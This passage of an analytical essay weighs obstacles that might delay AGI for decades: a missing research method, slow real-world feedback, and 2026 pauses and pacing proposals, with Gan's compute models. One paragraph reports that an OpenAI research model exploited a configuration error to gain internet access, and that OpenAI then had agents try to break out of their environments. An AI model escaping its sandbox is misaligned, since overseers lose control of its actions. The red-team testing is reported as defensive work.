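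How much this would shorten the search depends on how much extra effort helps. Suppose researchers now have a 3% chance each year of finding the method, which gives a median wait of 23 years. The table shows the median wait if they increase their effort, for different values of *λ*, the exponent in the research equation that describes how much additional researchers contribute:

| Value of *λ* | Present effort | 10 times the effort | 100 times the effort |
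|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23 years | 4.6 years | 11 months |
| 0.4 | 23 years | 9 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.1 | 23 years | 18 years | 15 years |

Davidson uses a value of 0.7. With a value near 0.1, as in the study Kannegieter cites, the search could take most of two decades even with a hundred times the effort.

The search could also take that long if the extra effort went into improving language models instead. While language models are earning trillions of dollars, companies have good reason to keep improving them rather than pay for an untested alternative. AI systems that learned from existing research may also be better at refining known methods than at replacing them. But companies would have to neglect the alternatives for 20 years while language models failed to reach AGI. The four largest technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, and 1% of that would provide more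 than $7 billion a year for other approaches.

This obstacle is compatible with the first claim only if AI can do about a fifth of cognitive work without the missing method. LeCun's criticisms make that less likely, because a system that plans badly would also struggle in many ordinary jobs. Existing methods would have to be good enough to add $10 trillion a year to output, yet unable to help researchers find a better method.

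### Experience that takes years to collect

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check its answers. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how its R1 model learned to reason by attempting mathematics and programming problems. A simple program rewarded answers that matched the known solution and code that passed its tests, so DeepSeek could train the model without a person judging each attempt.

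Later that year, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto considers that solution the best evidence that two American companies dominate frontier AI.

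Such practice matters more as other data run short. Chan and colleagues report that internet data are on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to produce useful examples for AI that outperforms them. In biology and some other fields, AI may have to learn from experiments that are slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

Money can pay for many experiments at once, but it cannot buy the result of a three-year trial in one year. If each round of learning depends on the results of the last, the waits add up. The times below are illustrative:

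| Task | Wait for a result | Ten rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a change to a program | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Trying a new way to sell a product | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Testing a drug on patients | 3 years | 30 years |

However, AGI only has to match a human professional, and doctors become competent without following ten drug trials one after another. They learn mostly from records of what happened to other people's patients. AI usually needs far more examples than a person does, but many copies can collect them at the same time. If AI needed 100 times as much experience as a manager with 20 years in the job, 2,000 copies could collect it in a year.

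Pooling experience in this way works for common jobs that produce results within months. It would not help much with rare or very slow work, such as steering a central bank through a financial crisis. Slow feedback would delay AGI by decades only if such work made up a meaningful share of all cognitive tasks and skills from other jobs were of little use for it.

The first claim makes this obstacle less plausible. If the world's roughly 30 million programmers earn $50,000 on average, their pay comes to $1.5 trillion, or about 3% of all wages. AI that does a fifth of cognitive work must therefore do a great deal of work that no program can check. Employers who use it for that work would also be giving it practice and recording the results.

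AI would not get this practice in fields where it isn't allowed. Suppose AI takes over much of the world's office work, but privacy law and professional rules keep it away from patients, courts and government decisions for 20 years. It could then add $10 trillion a year to output and still lack the experience to replace a doctor or a judge. Every large country would need similar rules, because AI that learned medicine in one could apply most of that knowledge in the others.

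### The pauses of 2026

Governments or companies could also delay AGI on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Amodei, and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide can build AI above a given level of capability.

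In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

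Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will start training its next generation of models at least six weeks later than planned, to improve their security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to research better models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that both companies had continued to release frontier models that autumn and said they aimed to moderate the pace of development without stopping it.

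In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposed law would require risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would limit how quickly AI can improve AI.

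The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as before. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China.

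### How growing compute weakens a limit

Gan's economic model gives an idea of how much a limit on research could lengthen takeoff, which in the model runs from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 during this period according to

**dF/dt = θ × e^(ρF) × √(xK)**

Here *K* is a company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it uses to research better models. The constant *θ* sets the overall pace, and *ρ* makes research with the same compute ten times as fast by the end. The square root means a company has to quadruple its research compute to double the speed of its research.

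At full speed, a company uses half its compute for this research and takes the hypothetical 18 months. The middle column below follows from Gan's equation. The right-hand column uses the same equation but freezes total compute at its starting level:

| Share of compute for research | Takeoff with growing compute | Takeoff with frozen compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 32 months |
| 25% | 22 months | 45 months |
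| 5% | 33 months | 8.3 years |
| 1% | 46 months | 19 years |

Halving the research share adds only about four months, because compute keeps growing and soon offsets much of the cut. Gan calculates that takeoff would stretch to 69 months if three competing companies followed a common rule. The rule is chosen to give them the best joint result after accounting for the risk of catastrophe. By the equation, the companies would then use only about 0.06% of their compute for research on better models. If one company adopted such a limit alone, its rivals would also slow down, but by less.

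Growing compute also makes a complete pause easier to undo. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that a company that starts a year late can follow the original full-speed schedule with an eighth of its compute, because its total compute quadruples during that year. It would still be a year behind, but it could use the other seven-eighths to go faster and make up time.

The same growth is also a problem for an agreement between countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that pause development and watch each other for secret research. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would have 16 times as much compute and need less than six months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond.

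Deterring secret research therefore takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one country after about 19 months. If both countries also carried out safety research that the other could verify, it would last about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about 32. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last.

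A cap on the size of training runs would not stop algorithms from improving. If software efficiency kept tripling each year while the largest run stayed the same size, effective compute would grow by 9.5 orders of magnitude in 20 years, more than the widest gap Davidson considers plausible. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a cap that started at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known run, would fall below 10²² FLOP after ten years. A run of that size would cost about $24,000 at the A100 rental price in Davidson's full report, so regulators would have to monitor a very large number of people. Software would probably improve more slowly under such a cap, but researchers could keep publishing better algorithms unless the law restricted that too.

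### Restraint that lasts for decades

The delays that companies have accepted or proposed so far are much shorter than the third claim requires:

| Restraint | Length | Number needed to fill 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 664 |
| Anthropic's delay in training | at least 6 weeks | up to 174 |
| Extra time that Amodei seeks | 1–2 years | 10–20 |
| Pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A | 5 years | 4 |

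Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The pause would begin once AI had reached the level of top human experts, which is beyond AGI as defined here. It would therefore delay superintelligence, but only the slower development before 2035 could lengthen the interval before AGI.

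A waiting period for each new model would delay AGI, but not by decades. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If it took seven generations of models to get from 20%-AI to AGI, and all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would add 14 to 21 months.

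A permanent ban could last long enough. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Its effect on AGI would depend on the level of ability it banned, because a law that banned only AI far beyond human ability would still allow AI that matched human professionals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

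Countries have restrained themselves for decades before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with nearly every country taking part. But industry had found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, whereas an economy already earning trillions of dollars from AI would have no comparable substitute for better AI. Rivalry between countries also makes restraint harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

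Deliberate restraint fits the first claim better than the other obstacles do, because people could still use existing models while the development of new ones was limited. Gan considers a form of pause that would give customers all the compute companies had used for research, which could increase AI's economic effects. A freeze on total compute would be harder to reconcile with the first claim, because it would leave fewer chips to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

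Governments would also have to act at the right time. If they stopped development before 20%-AI existed, AI might never add $10 trillion a year. If they waited until it did, they might have only a few years to agree on limits before AGI arrived. A serious accident could persuade them to act in that time, but they would then have to enforce the limits for 20 years while compute became cheaper and algorithms improved.

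### Several shorter delays

Several shorter delays could add up to 20 years if they happen one after another. For example, researchers might need eight years to find a new method, governments might then pause its development for five, and AI might need another seven to learn the slowest jobs. If all three delays began at the same time, AGI would be only eight years away.

The obstacles could also prolong one another. A pause in research on better models would slow the search for a missing method, and a method found late would leave AI less time to gain experience of slow work. But a new method that let AI learn from as few examples as people do would make slow feedback much less of a problem.
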